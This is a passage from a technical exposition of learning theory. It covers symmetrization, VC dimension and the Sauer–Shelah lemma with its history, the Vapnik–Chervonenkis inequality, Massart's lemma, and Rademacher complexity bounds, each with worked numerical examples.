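This reverse inequality is called desymmetrization, and its proof runs the earlier steps backward. First center each function by subtracting its mean, R(h). Since R(h) is also the mean of f(Z′_i), Jensen's inequality lets us put the ghost sample back:

E sup over F of (1/n) Σ σ_i [f(Z_i) − R(h)] ≤ E sup over F of (1/n) Σ σ_i [f(Z_i) − f(Z′_i)]

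The sign identity lets us drop the signs on the right, which leaves the expected supremum of R̂(h) − R̂′(h). This difference is the sum of R̂(h) − R(h) and R(h) − R̂′(h). Splitting the supremum once more gives the first two terms of the bound.

The last term accounts for the centering. Let σ̄ be the average of the n signs. The signed average of f exceeds that of the centered function by R(h)σ̄. Because R(h) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is at most the positive part of σ̄, max(σ̄, 0). By symmetry, the expected positive part is half of E|σ̄|, and E|σ̄| is at most the standard deviation of σ̄, which is 1/√n. The correction is therefore at most 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for 10,000 examples.

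Some correction of this size is necessary. For example, if a class contains only two functions, one with loss 0 on every example and the other with loss 1, their training errors always equal their true errors, so both gaps are 0. The random signs still make Rad(F) positive. It equals the expected positive part of σ̄, which is about 0.4/√n.

The two inequalities together show that Rad(F) goes to zero exactly when the expected largest gaps in both directions go to zero. For losses between 0 and 1, this is the same as uniform convergence. *Symmetrization Inequality and Measurability* (Xie, 2021) states a similar equivalence for the uniform central limit theorem, a finer result describing the shape of the fluctuations across the whole class.

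### Comparing two halves of the real sample

Random signs split the sample into two groups, one with sign +1 and one with sign −1, and Rademacher complexity compares f on the two groups. A fixed split into equal halves serves almost as well. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, study the maximum discrepancy, which for even n is

D̂ = sup over F of [ (2/n) Σ_{i ≤ n/2} f(Z_i) − (2/n) Σ_{i > n/2} f(Z_i) ]

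Its expected value D bounds the expected largest gap without a factor of 2. The proof uses the sign identity with fixed signs, +1 for the first half of the pairs and −1 for the second, and splits the supremum as before. The balanced signs preserve the cancellation, and each of the two resulting terms is D/2.

In binary classification, a learner can compute D̂ by training on altered data. Flipping an example's label swaps losses of 0 and 1. If we flip all the labels in the first half, D̂ equals 1 minus twice the lowest error rate any hypothesis achieves on the altered sample. A class that can fit the altered labels perfectly has D̂ = 1, so its bound is vacuous. Replacing one example changes D̂ by at most 2/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality a single sample of 10,000 examples gives D to within 0.027 with 95% confidence.

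How far apart are D and 2 Rad(F)? For functions with values between −1 and 1, the proof of Bartlett and Mendelson's Lemma 3 gives

|D − 2 Rad(F)| ≤ 4√(2/n)

The proof groups the sign vectors by their sum N. Because the examples are independent and identically distributed, the expected supremum depends only on the number of positive signs. The group with N = 0 contains the balanced splits, whose expected supremum gives D. N is seldom exactly 0, but |N| is typically only about √n, and the expected supremum changes slowly with N. Averaging over N gives a difference of order 1/√n.

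The lemma itself is less symmetric, because Bartlett and Mendelson define Rademacher complexity with an absolute value inside the supremum. Their lower bound on D therefore contains only half the complexity, unless the class includes the negative of each of its functions. At 10,000 examples, the error term 4√(2/n) is 0.057, which is large compared with many gaps one would like to detect. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing that the two quantities shrink at similar rates than for converting one into the other.

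### Gaussian multipliers

The multipliers can be standard normal variables g_1, ..., g_n instead of +1 or −1. Evarist Giné and Joel Zinn used normal multipliers systematically in a 1984 paper on limit theorems for empirical processes, the collections of differences between sample averages and true means over a class. Seven other probabilists, including Pollard, discussed the paper in *Some Limit Theorems for Empirical Processes* (Alexander, Dudley and colleagues, 1984). According to Wellner, Gilles Pisier and Xavier Fernique had apparently each discovered the underlying multiplier inequality in 1977 or 1978, but it first appeared in print in Giné and Zinn's paper.

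Passing from signs to Gaussian variables takes one line. A normal variable has the same distribution as a random sign times an independent magnitude |g_i|, and the mean magnitude is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Holding the examples and signs fixed, we replace each magnitude by its mean and apply Jensen's inequality:

√(2/π) · Rad(F) ≤ E sup over F of (1/n) Σ g_i f(Z_i)

The right side is the Gaussian complexity of the class, normalized here in the same way as the Rademacher complexity. Dividing both sides by 0.80 and doubling shows that the expected largest gap is at most about 2.51 times the Gaussian complexity, compared with 2 times the Rademacher complexity.

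In the other direction, the bound can require a larger factor. Bartlett and Mendelson cite a result of Nicole Tomczak-Jaegermann's that Gaussian complexity exceeds Rademacher complexity by at most a factor of order ln n. Random signs all have magnitude 1, but the largest of n normal variables grows slowly with n, and this large multiplier can increase Gaussian complexity when the class contains functions concentrated on a few examples.

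What Gaussian multipliers offer in exchange is a very simple structure. Once the data are fixed, the sums for any collection of functions are jointly normal with mean zero. For two functions f and f₂, the difference between their averages has variance

(1/n²) Σ [ f(Z_i) − f₂(Z_i) ]²

The expected supremum depends only on these variances, which measure how far apart the functions in the class are on the sample, so mathematicians can compare a complicated class with a simpler one. Bartlett and Mendelson do this with Slepian's lemma. In the form they use, if every pair of functions in one class is at most as far apart as the matching pair in another, the first class's expected supremum is at most twice the second's. They apply it to rules that combine the outputs of several binary rules by a fixed logical formula, and find that the Gaussian complexity of the combined class is at most twice the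 sum of the complexities of its parts.

In *Asymptotics via Empirical Processes*, Pollard (1989) called Gaussian symmetrization "the least technical of the techniques" to emerge from a decade of research on empirical processes. Wellner lists other multipliers that work, including centered Poisson and exponential variables. If the multipliers have mean zero but are not symmetric, the inequality still holds with an extra factor of 2√2.

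Multipliers also explain the bootstrap, a method that estimates the uncertainty of a statistic by drawing new samples from the original one with replacement. A bootstrap sample gives each example a random weight equal to the number of times it appears. These weights always add up to n, so unlike the signs, they are not independent, but reordering them does not change their joint distribution. For such weights, Jens Praestgaard and Wellner proved a multiplier inequality in which a random permutation replaces the Rademacher signs.

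## Counting the patterns a class can produce

With the 2n examples fixed, hypotheses that agree on all 2n inputs have the same difference in error between the two samples under every swap, so we can keep one from each such group. The supremum becomes a maximum over a finite list, and we can apply the union bound by adding the tail bound 2 exp(−nε²/8) once for each hypothesis on the list.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* describes the same grouping in terms of the learner's choice. A learner can use the data to choose between groups, but any choice within a group must be based on something else and so adds no bias.

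The list of labelings must stay the same while the swaps vary, and it does, because a swap exchanges examples between the samples without changing the combined set of 2n examples. Suppose the class contains every binary rule and all the inputs are distinct. Then under any arrangement, some labeling errs on every example in the ghost sample and nowhere else. If we kept only that labeling for each arrangement, the list would have length one, and the tail bound would wrongly imply that a large difference between the samples is very unlikely, when the largest difference is 1 under every arrangement. The bound doesn't apply here because it requires a labeling chosen before the coin tosses, and this one depends on them.

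### The growth function and the VC dimension

The growth function G(m) is the largest number of distinct labelings that the class produces on m points, over all placements of the points. Counting the labelings for one placement therefore gives only a lower bound on G(m), and proving an upper bound requires limiting the number of labelings for every placement.

A class shatters a set of m points if it produces all 2^m labelings of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets. Threshold rules shatter any single point but no two points, because they cannot output 1 on the right-hand point and 0 on the left-hand one. Half-planes shatter the corners of a triangle but no set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no half-plane contains it alone, and if the four form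 a quadrilateral, no half-plane contains one pair of opposite corners and excludes the other pair.

| Class | Growth function G(m) | G(10) | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the line | m + 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Half-planes with the origin on their boundary | 2m | 20 | 2 |
| Half-planes that exclude the origin | 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 | 56 | 2 |
| All half-planes | m² − m + 2 | 92 | 3 |
| Open subsets of [0, 1] | 2^m | 1,024 | infinite |

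Vapnik and Chervonenkis count the labelings for half-spaces by exchanging the roles of points and rules. Their half-spaces in k dimensions consist of the points x whose inner product with a vector φ is at least 1, so none of them contains the origin. Each φ is one rule. For a fixed input x, the boundary between the rules that contain x and those that do not is a hyperplane in the space of all φ. So m inputs give m hyperplanes, which cut that space into regions, and all the rules in one region label the inputs identically. Counting labelings now means counting regions. In the plane, a new line crosses the m − 1 earlier ones in at most m − 1 places. These crossings divide it into at most m pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. In k dimensions the largest number of regions is

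C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, k)

Half-spaces in k dimensions whose boundaries need not pass through the origin have VC dimension k + 1, which is also their number of free parameters. The two numbers are not equal in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a class of sine functions with one parameter and infinite VC dimension. For instance, let the rule with parameter a output 1 when sin(ax) is positive, and take the inputs 2, 4, 8, ..., 2^m. Write a/π as a binary fraction 0.b₁b₂b₃..., with an extra digit 1 after b_m so that no sine is zero. Multiplying by 2^i moves the point i places to the right, so the whole part of 2^i·a/π ends in the digit b_i. The sine is positive exactly when that whole part is even, so the rule outputs 1 on the i-th input exactly when b_i = 0. Since we can choose the digits freely, the class can produce every pattern of outputs on these m inputs, for any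 m.

### The counting lemma

Shattering seems to tell us only where G(m) first drops below 2^m. A class that shatters no set of 12 points has at most 4,095 labelings of any 12 points, one fewer than the maximum. But losing one labeling on every set of 12 points rules out nearly all labelings of larger sets. If the VC dimension is d,

G(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, d)

With d = 11 and m = 100, the right side is about 1.6 × 10^14, while 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30.

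The proof is by induction on the number of points. We write S(m, d) for the sum on the right. Given any family of labelings of m points that shatters no d + 1 of them, we delete the last point. Let a be the number of shortened labelings that come from only one labeling in the family, and b the number that come from two, one for each label of the last point. The family then has a + 2b = (a + b) + b members.

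The a + b shortened labelings still shatter no d + 1 points, so by induction there are at most S(m − 1, d) of them. The b labelings that extend both ways shatter no d points. If they did, the original family would shatter those d points together with the last point, because each of the b labelings allows both values there. So b is at most S(m − 1, d − 1). Since C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1) = C(m, i), the two bounds add up to S(m, d).

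The induction has two base cases, and S equals 1 in both. With no points, the only labeling is the empty one. With d = 0, the family shatters no single point, so all its members agree on every point and it contains only one labeling.

For example, thresholds on four points produce the five labelings 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. Deleting the last point leaves 000, 100, 110 and 111, of which only 111 extends both ways. So a = 3, b = 1, and the total is (a + b) + b = 4 + 1 = 5, which equals S(4, 1).

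For calculations, a simpler bound is convenient. When m ≥ d ≥ 1,

S(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d

For m ≥ d, the sum Σ C(m, i) over i from 0 to d is at most (em/d)^d, the form given in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026). Multiplying the i-th term by (m/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1, gives a new sum equal to (m/d)^d times Σ C(m, i)(d/m)^i. By the binomial theorem, the second factor is at most (1 + d/m)^m, which is at most e^d.

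G(m) is therefore either 2^m for every m or, from some point on, below a fixed power of m. The lemma's bound can't be improved in terms of d alone, since there are exactly S(m, d) labelings of m points with at most d ones, and these shatter no set of d + 1 points. Half-planes that exclude the origin also reach the bound. Half-planes with the origin on their boundary have the same VC dimension but produce at most 6 labelings of three points, where the lemma allows 7.

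*VC-Dimension vs Degree* (2025) proves the lemma without induction on the points. If a function on all 2^m labelings is zero outside a family of VC dimension d but not zero everywhere, then, written as a polynomial in the m labels, it has degree at least m − d. A polynomial of lower degree that is zero outside the family is therefore zero everywhere. The polynomials of degree below m − d form a space of dimension S(m, m − d − 1), and their values outside the family determine them, so at least that many labelings lie outside and at most S(m, d) lie in the family. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) uses polynomials in a similar way to find the best possible count when there are k labels instead of two.

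### Who found the lemma

Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced the lemma in 1968 and published a proof in 1971. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published it in 1972, and Shelah credited Micha Perles. The 1971 paper uses the induction above, but its sum runs to d + 1 instead of d. For thresholds on 20,000 points, this gives an upper bound of about 200 million labelings, while Sauer's bound is 20,001, the exact number.

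The four came to the lemma for different reasons. *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, a page on Léon Bottou's website, reconstructs the history from the papers and letters. Sauer's paper gives no motive except that Paul Erdős had passed on the question in Nice. Much later, when asked, Sauer recalled that Erdős had raised it on a visit to Calgary and that a proof followed within a few weeks. Shelah was working in mathematical logic, on how infinite sets look when described by a finite number of predicates. The mathematicians Emmanuel Kowalski and J. Michael Steele both reported trouble finding the lemma in Shelah's papers, and Richard Dudley eventually pointed to a definition in one of them.

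Sauer also told Bottou he had heard that Shelah asked Perles to prove such a lemma, that Perles did, that both forgot about it, and that Shelah later asked Perles to prove it again.

The question may have reached Erdős from Moscow. The 1968 note, which omitted the proof, appeared in English the same year. That would explain why Erdős asked whether the statement was true without naming anyone who had conjectured it. Bottou finds this route suggestive but not certain, and Sauer's memory doesn't settle it.

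Names for the lemma still vary. *On the Column Number of Delta-Modular Matrices* (2026) calls it the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma and adds that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had proved a slightly weaker form earlier. *VC-Dimension vs Degree* includes all five names in the theorem's title.

### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality

We can now put the 1971 theorem together. The ghost-sample lemma replaces the largest gap with the largest difference between two samples, at the cost of a factor of 2 and half of ε. For each fixed set of 2n points, the union bound then adds up at most G(2n) copies of the tail bound. The result doesn't depend on which points we fixed, so it also holds on average over them:

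P( sup over H of |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 · G(2n) · 2 exp(−nε²/8) = 4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8)

This holds for every n, since the right side is above 3 when n is below 2/ε². *My first VC bound* applies the same steps to R(h) − R̂(h) without the absolute value, which replaces the 4 with a 2.

If d is finite, G(2n) grows like a power of n, so the exponential factor shrinks faster than G(2n) grows, and the class has uniform convergence. If the class shatters sets of every size, G(2n) is 4^n, and the bound is vacuous for every n because 4^n is much larger than exp(nε²/8).

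For thresholds with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4 × 20,001 × exp(−12.5), or about 0.30, which is a nontrivial but weak guarantee. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, which is specific to thresholds, bounds the same probability below 3 in 10^87. At 95% confidence, the general bound gives a width of 0.107, compared with 0.0136 from the threshold-specific inequality.

Half-spaces in ten dimensions have d = 11. To guarantee a gap of at most ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence, we need

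4 (2en/11)^11 exp(−0.0003125 n) ≤ 0.05

or, after taking logarithms, 0.0003125 n ≥ ln 80 + 11 ln(2en/11). At n = 447,200 the left side is 139.75 and the right side is just below it, so about 447,000 examples are enough. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality needs 738.

The exponent explains far more of the difference than the counting does. Using the exact sum S(2n, 11) instead of its simple bound lowers the requirement to about 440,000. The looser sum in the 1971 paper gives about 479,000, so Sauer's improvement reduces the requirement by roughly 8% here. Hoeffding's exponent, 2nε², is sixteen times nε²/8. Halving ε accounts for a factor of 4, and comparing two noisy samples instead of one sample with a fixed mean accounts for another factor of 4. Devroye's longer ghost sample recovers Hoeffding's exponent and reduces the requirement to roughly a tenth.

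### Massart's lemma and the expected gap

In the expectation version of the proof, the ghost sample has already disappeared, and what remains is the Rademacher complexity on n points. With the sample fixed, each labeling gives a vector of n losses. The class therefore becomes a finite set A of vectors, and we need the expected maximum over A of their signed sums. Kakade and Tewari (2008), in *Massart's Finite Class Lemma and Growth Function*, prove the bound that Pascal Massart introduced for this purpose. If every vector in A has Euclidean length at most r,

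E max over A of (1/n) Σ σ_i a_i ≤ (r/n) √( 2 ln |A| )

Let μ be the expected maximum of Σ σ_i a_i, without the factor 1/n, and let λ be any positive number. By Jensen's inequality, exp(λμ) is at most the expectation of exp(λ max Σ σ_i a_i). The largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, so

exp(λμ) ≤ Σ over A of E exp( λ Σ σ_i a_i )

This is the union bound again, applied to exponentials instead of probabilities. The signs are independent, so each expectation is a product of factors ½(exp(λa_i) + exp(−λa_i)). Comparing power series shows that each factor is at most exp(λ²a_i²/2), and so each product is at most exp(λ²r²/2). Taking logarithms gives

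μ ≤ ln|A|/λ + λr²/2

The choice λ = √(2 ln|A|)/r makes the two terms equal and gives μ ≤ r√(2 ln|A|). Dividing by n completes the proof.

Losses of 0 and 1 give vectors of length at most √n. We can halve this by subtracting 1/2 from every loss. The subtraction changes each signed sum by the same amount, whose mean is zero, so the expected maximum stays the same, but every entry is now 1/2 or −1/2 and every vector has length √n/2. Then Rad(F) is at most ½√(2 ln G(n)/n), and the factor of 2 from symmetrization cancels the ½:

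E sup over H of (R(h) − R̂(h)) ≤ √( 2 ln G(n) / n )

For thresholds at n = 10,000, G(n) is 10,001 and its natural logarithm is 9.21, so the expected largest gap is at most 0.043. McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.0122 for 95% confidence, giving a bound of 0.055. The one-sided form of the 1971 inequality gives 0.104. For the half-spaces above, bounding the expected gap and then applying McDiarmid's inequality, instead of using the 1971 inequality, reduces the number of examples needed for a one-sided guarantee from about 445,000 to about 105,000.

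Both routes leave a factor of ln n in the squared width. The special inequality for thresholds doesn't have this factor, and a finer way of counting removes it for every class with finite VC dimension.

### When uniform convergence holds for one distribution

The growth function takes the worst placement of the points, but the proof needs only the labelings on points that the distribution actually produces. Let N_n be the number of labelings that the class produces on a random sample of n examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis define the entropy of the class as

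H(n) = E log₂ N_n

and prove that uniform convergence holds for the given distribution if and only if H(n)/n goes to zero.

A labeling of a combined sample consists of a labeling of each part, so the number of labelings of the whole is at most the product of the numbers for the parts. Taking logarithms and averaging over samples gives H(n + m) ≤ H(n) + H(m). H(n)/n therefore converges to a limit c between 0 and 1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also show that (log₂ N_n)/n is close to c on almost every large sample.

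Suppose first that c = 0. On nearly all sets of 2n points, the number of labelings is then at most 2^(nε²/8). The union bound over these labelings is

2 · 2^(nε²/8) · exp(−nε²/8) = 2 (2/e)^(nε²/8)

and this goes to zero because 2 is less than e. The remaining sets of points have vanishing probability, so the largest difference between the two samples goes to zero in probability, and with it the largest gap.

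If c is positive, the number of labelings grows exponentially. For a small enough fraction q, the sum S(2n, 2qn) grows more slowly than the number of labelings of the 2n points, so by the contrapositive of the counting lemma, the class must shatter about 2qn of those points. If all 2n points are split at random into halves, about qn of the shattered points land in each half. Some hypothesis in the class outputs 1 on every shattered point in the first half and 0 on every shattered point in the second.

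We can't control what this hypothesis does on the other points, but we chose it by looking only at how the shattered points split. The other points therefore still divide at random, and the hypothesis outputs 1 about equally often on those in each half. Overall, its frequencies in the two halves differ by about q, however large n is. So the largest difference between the samples does not go to zero, and by the reverse inequality for ghost samples, neither does the largest gap. In fact, for some ε > 0 the probability that the largest gap exceeds ε goes to 1, so in a class that lacks uniform convergence, nearly every large sample is misleading about some hypothesis.

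Michel Talagrand later described this failure more exactly. His result, as reported in *Uniform convergence of Vapnik–Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling* (Adams and Nobel, 2010), applies to distributions that give no single point positive probability. For these distributions, uniform convergence fails if and only if there is a region of positive probability where the class almost surely shatters the set of sample points that fall in it, however many there are. For open sets and uniform inputs, that region is the whole interval. Uniform convergence also fails for a class that can fit arbitrary labels in only one such region and behaves well elsewhere.

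### A guarantee for every distribution

The condition on H(n) depends on the distribution, which the learner does not know. If the VC dimension d is finite, the condition holds for every distribution, since H(n) is then at most d log₂(en/d). A finite VC dimension also gives one sample size that works for every distribution, because the bound in the 1971 inequality depends only on n, ε and the growth function.

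If the VC dimension is infinite, no such sample size exists. For any n, the class shatters some set of 100n points. Suppose the inputs are uniform on this set and every correct label is 0. Every sample of size n contains at most n of the points, so some hypothesis outputs 0 on those and 1 on the rest. Its training error is 0 and its true error is at least 0.99. *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory* (2010) states that a sample size that depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

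The distribution in this argument changes with n. If we fix the distribution first and then let n grow, a class of infinite VC dimension may still have uniform convergence. *The universal Glivenko-Cantelli property* (van Handel, 2010) discusses the class of all finite sets of natural numbers, which shatters every finite set of inputs. A sample with k distinct values has 2^k labelings, so H(n)/n is the expected number of distinct values divided by n. For any fixed distribution on the natural numbers, this ratio goes to zero because almost all draws in a large sample repeat earlier values.

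The convergence can be arbitrarily slow, though. With inputs uniform on the first million natural numbers, a sample of 10,000 contains about 9,950 distinct values. The set of those values has frequency 1 in the sample and probability about 0.01, so the largest gap is about 0.99. A sample of a billion would contain each number about a thousand times, and the gap would be small. But a learner who doesn't know whether the inputs range over a million numbers or a trillion can't tell in advance how large a sample is needed.

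## Rademacher complexity as a capacity measure computed from data

The growth function measures a class at the worst possible placement of the points. A guarantee that must hold for every distribution can be far too loose for the one that produced the learner's sample. Koltchinskii's 2001 paper *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* attributes this to a "hierarchy of non-optimal upper bounds". The usual VC penalty allows for the least favorable distribution, and its constants are not optimal. For some neural networks the VC dimension is unknown, so the penalty also relies on an upper bound for it. Koltchinskii argues that such penalties restrict classes needlessly and require prohibitively large samples.

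The remedy was to stop the symmetrization argument one step earlier. The sign step leaves the supremum over the loss class of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i). Vapnik and Chervonenkis went on to count labelings, which discards most of the information in the sample. The learner can instead compute the signed supremum from the losses on the sample and random coin tosses, and use it as the penalty. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi developed the same idea in *Model Selection and Error Estimation* at about the same time, as did Bartlett and Mendelson. Probabilists had used random signs in this way for about twenty years, but mainly in proofs.

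### From the sample to a guarantee

The empirical Rademacher complexity averages over the signs only and keeps the sample fixed:

R̂ad(F) = E_σ sup over F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i)

Its average over samples is Rad(F). To replace one with the other, we need to know how far R̂ad(F) strays from its mean.

McDiarmid's inequality answers this for any function g of n independent variables that no single variable can change by much. If changing the i-th variable alone never changes g by more than c_i, then

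P( g − E g ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / Σ c_i² )

and the same bound holds for deviations below the mean. The proof reveals the variables one at a time and follows the expected value of g given those revealed so far. This running prediction starts at E g and ends at g. The i-th step has mean zero given the past and lies in an interval of length at most c_i, so a lemma of Hoeffding's bounds the conditional mean of exp(λ · step) by exp(λ²c_i²/8). Multiplying these bounds gives

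E exp( λ(g − E g) ) ≤ exp( λ² Σ c_i² / 8 )

By Markov's inequality, the probability above is then at most exp(−λt + λ² Σ c_i²/8), and choosing λ = 4t/Σ c_i² gives the result.

As with the largest gap, replacing one training example changes R̂ad(F) by at most 1/n, because for each choice of signs only one term of the sum changes. We apply McDiarmid's inequality to both quantities, each with failure probability δ/2. The largest gap then exceeds its mean by at most √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), and

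Rad(F) ≤ R̂ad(F) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

By the symmetrization inequality, the mean of the largest gap is at most 2 Rad(F). The factor of 2 doubles the second square root, so the square root appears three times in total. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ 2 R̂ad(F) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) use this form in *Mathematics of Data Science*. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.041. Applying McDiarmid's inequality only once, to the largest gap minus 2R̂ad(F), reduces this term slightly. This difference changes by at most 3/n when one example changes, and has mean at most zero, so ln(1/δ) can replace ln(2/δ) and the term falls to 0.037. Koltchinskii uses this shortcut for a single draw of signs and credits it to Don Hush and Clint Scovel.

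The class of all finite sets of natural numbers, from the previous section, shows the benefit of measuring capacity on the sample. Its VC dimension is infinite, so the VC bound is vacuous for every sample. Suppose every correct label is 0 and a sample of 10,000 contains only ten different numbers, about 1,000 times each. The best set for given signs includes the numbers whose signs have a positive sum. This gives R̂ad(F) ≈ 0.013, and the gap is at most about 0.066. If the inputs instead range over the first million numbers, nearly every number in the sample appears only once, and the best set includes almost exactly the examples with sign +1. R̂ad(F) is then about 0.50 and the bound is vacuous, which is correct because the largest gap is about 0.99. The learner can tell these cases apart from the sample without knowing the distribution.

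### Choosing between classes

The new penalty was first used in structural risk minimization, Vapnik's method for choosing between classes of different sizes. The learner lists the classes in advance, adds a penalty for each class to the lowest training error in it, and picks the class with the smallest total. The ideal penalty would be the expected largest gap between training error and true error in the class, which depends on the unknown distribution. Koltchinskii proves that the computable penalty does nearly as well. With high probability, the true error of the chosen hypothesis is at most the smallest sum, over all the classes, of the lowest true error in the class and five times its ideal penalty, plus a term of order 1/√n.

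Bartlett and colleagues prove a similar result for the penalty 2R̂ad(F) and calculate how much searching through the list of classes adds to the bound. For the k-th class and n examples, the search adds about 3√(ln k / n), or 0.046 for the tenth class and 10,000 examples.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, also report experimental support from Lozano, who found that Rademacher penalties did better than both VC penalties and cross-validation on a test problem called intervals model selection. A single test problem is weak evidence that Rademacher penalties do better in general, especially against cross-validation, which measures error directly on held-out examples.

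### Two conventions

Papers define Rademacher complexity in different ways, and mixing the definitions can produce false bounds. For a class H of classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, Bartlett and Mendelson define

R_n(H) = E sup over H of | (2/n) Σ σ_i h(X_i) |

with 2/n in place of 1/n and an absolute value. One of their theorems states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

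R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + R_n(H)/2 + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

We can replace R_n(H)/2 with Rad(H), the complexity of the outputs in our normalization, because dividing by 2 cancels the 2 in the definition of R_n(H) and their proof does not need the absolute value. The loss of h is (1 − Y h(X))/2. Multiplying a random sign by −Y leaves it a fair random sign, and the constant 1/2 contributes nothing on average, so Rad(F) = Rad(H)/2. Their penalty is therefore 2 Rad(F), as in the symmetrization inequality. Substituting our Rad(H) for their R_n(H) while keeping the division by 2 would give half the penalty that the proof justifies.

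The absolute value matters most for very small classes. In our convention, a single function has Rademacher complexity 0 because its signed sum has mean zero. With the absolute value and the factor 1/n, a function that always equals 1 has complexity of about 0.8/√n.

### Fitting random labels

For outputs of +1 and −1, the average (1/n) Σ σ_i h(X_i) equals 1 minus twice the fraction of examples on which h disagrees with the signs. The signs thus act as random labels, and

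2 R̂ad(F) = R̂ad(H) = 1 − 2ē

where ē is the lowest error rate that any hypothesis achieves on random labels, averaged over the labelings. If the best hypothesis typically gets 45% of random labels wrong, the penalty is 0.10. If the class can fit any labels perfectly, as large neural networks often can, the penalty is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The correct labels do not appear in the formula, so the learner can compute the penalty before seeing them. Koltchinskii gives the intuition that a reasonable class should separate the two kinds of examples when the labels are correct, but not when someone has assigned them at random.

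This also gives a way to estimate Rademacher complexity by replacing the labels with random signs chosen by coin toss and minimizing the training error. One such run on 10,000 examples estimates Rad(H) to within 0.027 with 95% confidence, which is as accurate as the maximum discrepancy. Averaging over repeated runs with new signs on the same inputs gives R̂ad(H) to any desired precision.

Computing the penalty requires finding the lowest error any hypothesis in the class achieves on random labels, which Bartlett and Mendelson note is hard for interesting classes. A search that misses this minimum underestimates the penalty. If a training algorithm reaches 40% error on random labels when some hypothesis in the class reaches 20%, the estimated penalty is 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the guarantee for the whole class no longer holds. Bartlett and colleagues point out that if the algorithm minimizes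 exactly over some smaller class, and uses the same smaller class on the real labels, the theorem applies to that class. This argument doesn't work for an algorithm that merely gets stuck in different places on different labels. Theorists therefore usually derive upper bounds on R̂ad(F) by hand.

### Thresholds and the random walk

The calculation is exact for threshold rules. Let every correct label be 0, so that h_a errs on the inputs at or below a. If we sort n distinct inputs, each threshold errs on the first k of them for some k from 0 to n. The signed sum of its losses is S_k = σ_1 + ... + σ_k, with S_0 = 0. These sums form a random walk that moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the supremum over thresholds of the signed average loss is M/n, where M is the walk's highest point.

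With n = 2 there are four equally likely walks:

| Signs | Walk | Highest point M |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | 0, −1, 0 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0, −1, −2 | 0 |

The mean of M is 3/4, so R̂ad(F) = 3/8.

For larger n we can use a reflection argument. Take a walk that reaches height k, and reverse every step after it first gets there. This turns a walk that ends below k into one that ends above k, and the reverse, so the two kinds are equally common. Every walk that ends above k must have reached k on the way. Hence

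P(M ≥ k) = P(S_n ≥ k) + P(S_n > k)

Adding this up over k = 1, 2, 3, ... gives

E M = E|S_n| − P(S_n > 0)

For n = 2 this is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, as in the table. For large n, the first term is about √(2n/π) and the second is less than 1/2. After division by n,

R̂ad(F) ≈ √( 2 / (πn) )

At n = 10,000 this is 0.008, so the expected largest gap is at most 0.016. Counting labelings and applying Massart's lemma gave a bound of 0.043, whose square contains a factor of ln n that the direct calculation avoids. The Rademacher complexity is the same for every sample of distinct inputs, so the final bound needs McDiarmid's inequality only for the gap. At 95% confidence, that bound is 0.028, compared with 0.055 from counting. Symmetrization still loosens the bound here, since the actual expected largest gap is only about 0.006.

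### Linear functions with bounded weights

Now consider the functions x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩, where the weight vector w has length at most B and every input has length at most r. Their signed average is the inner product of w with (1/n) Σ σ_i x_i. Among vectors of length at most B, the one that points in the same direction as this average gives the largest inner product, so

R̂ad = (B/n) E ‖ Σ σ_i x_i ‖ ≤ (B/n) √( E ‖ Σ σ_i x_i ‖² )

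by Jensen's inequality. Expanding the square gives a double sum of terms E[σ_i σ_j] ⟨x_i, x_j⟩. For i ≠ j the two signs are independent with mean zero, so only the terms with i = j remain, and they add up to Σ ‖x_i‖² ≤ nr². Therefore

R̂ad ≤ (B/n) √( Σ ‖x_i‖² ) ≤ Br/√n

The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates. With B = r = 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.01, whether the inputs have ten coordinates or ten million. By contrast, the VC dimension of half-spaces grows with the number of coordinates. The bound is exact when the inputs are orthogonal and have length r, because the signed sum then has length r√n for every choice of signs. When all the inputs are equal, the bound is only about 25% too high.

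Kernel methods, such as support vector machines with a nonlinear boundary, depend on this. They map each input to a vector in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions and work only with inner products K(x, x′) between these vectors. The squared length of the vector for x_i is K(x_i, x_i), so the learner can calculate the middle expression directly from the sample.

### Contraction and margins

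These linear functions output real numbers, but a classifier uses only the sign of the output. Dividing w by 1,000 doesn't change any signs, so a limit on the length of w can't restrict the number of labelings. The limit matters when the loss depends on the size of the output.

Suppose a function φ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that changing its input by t changes its output by at most L|t|. The contraction inequality states that applying such a function multiplies the complexity by at most L. For a class U of real-valued functions and L-Lipschitz functions φ_1, ..., φ_n,

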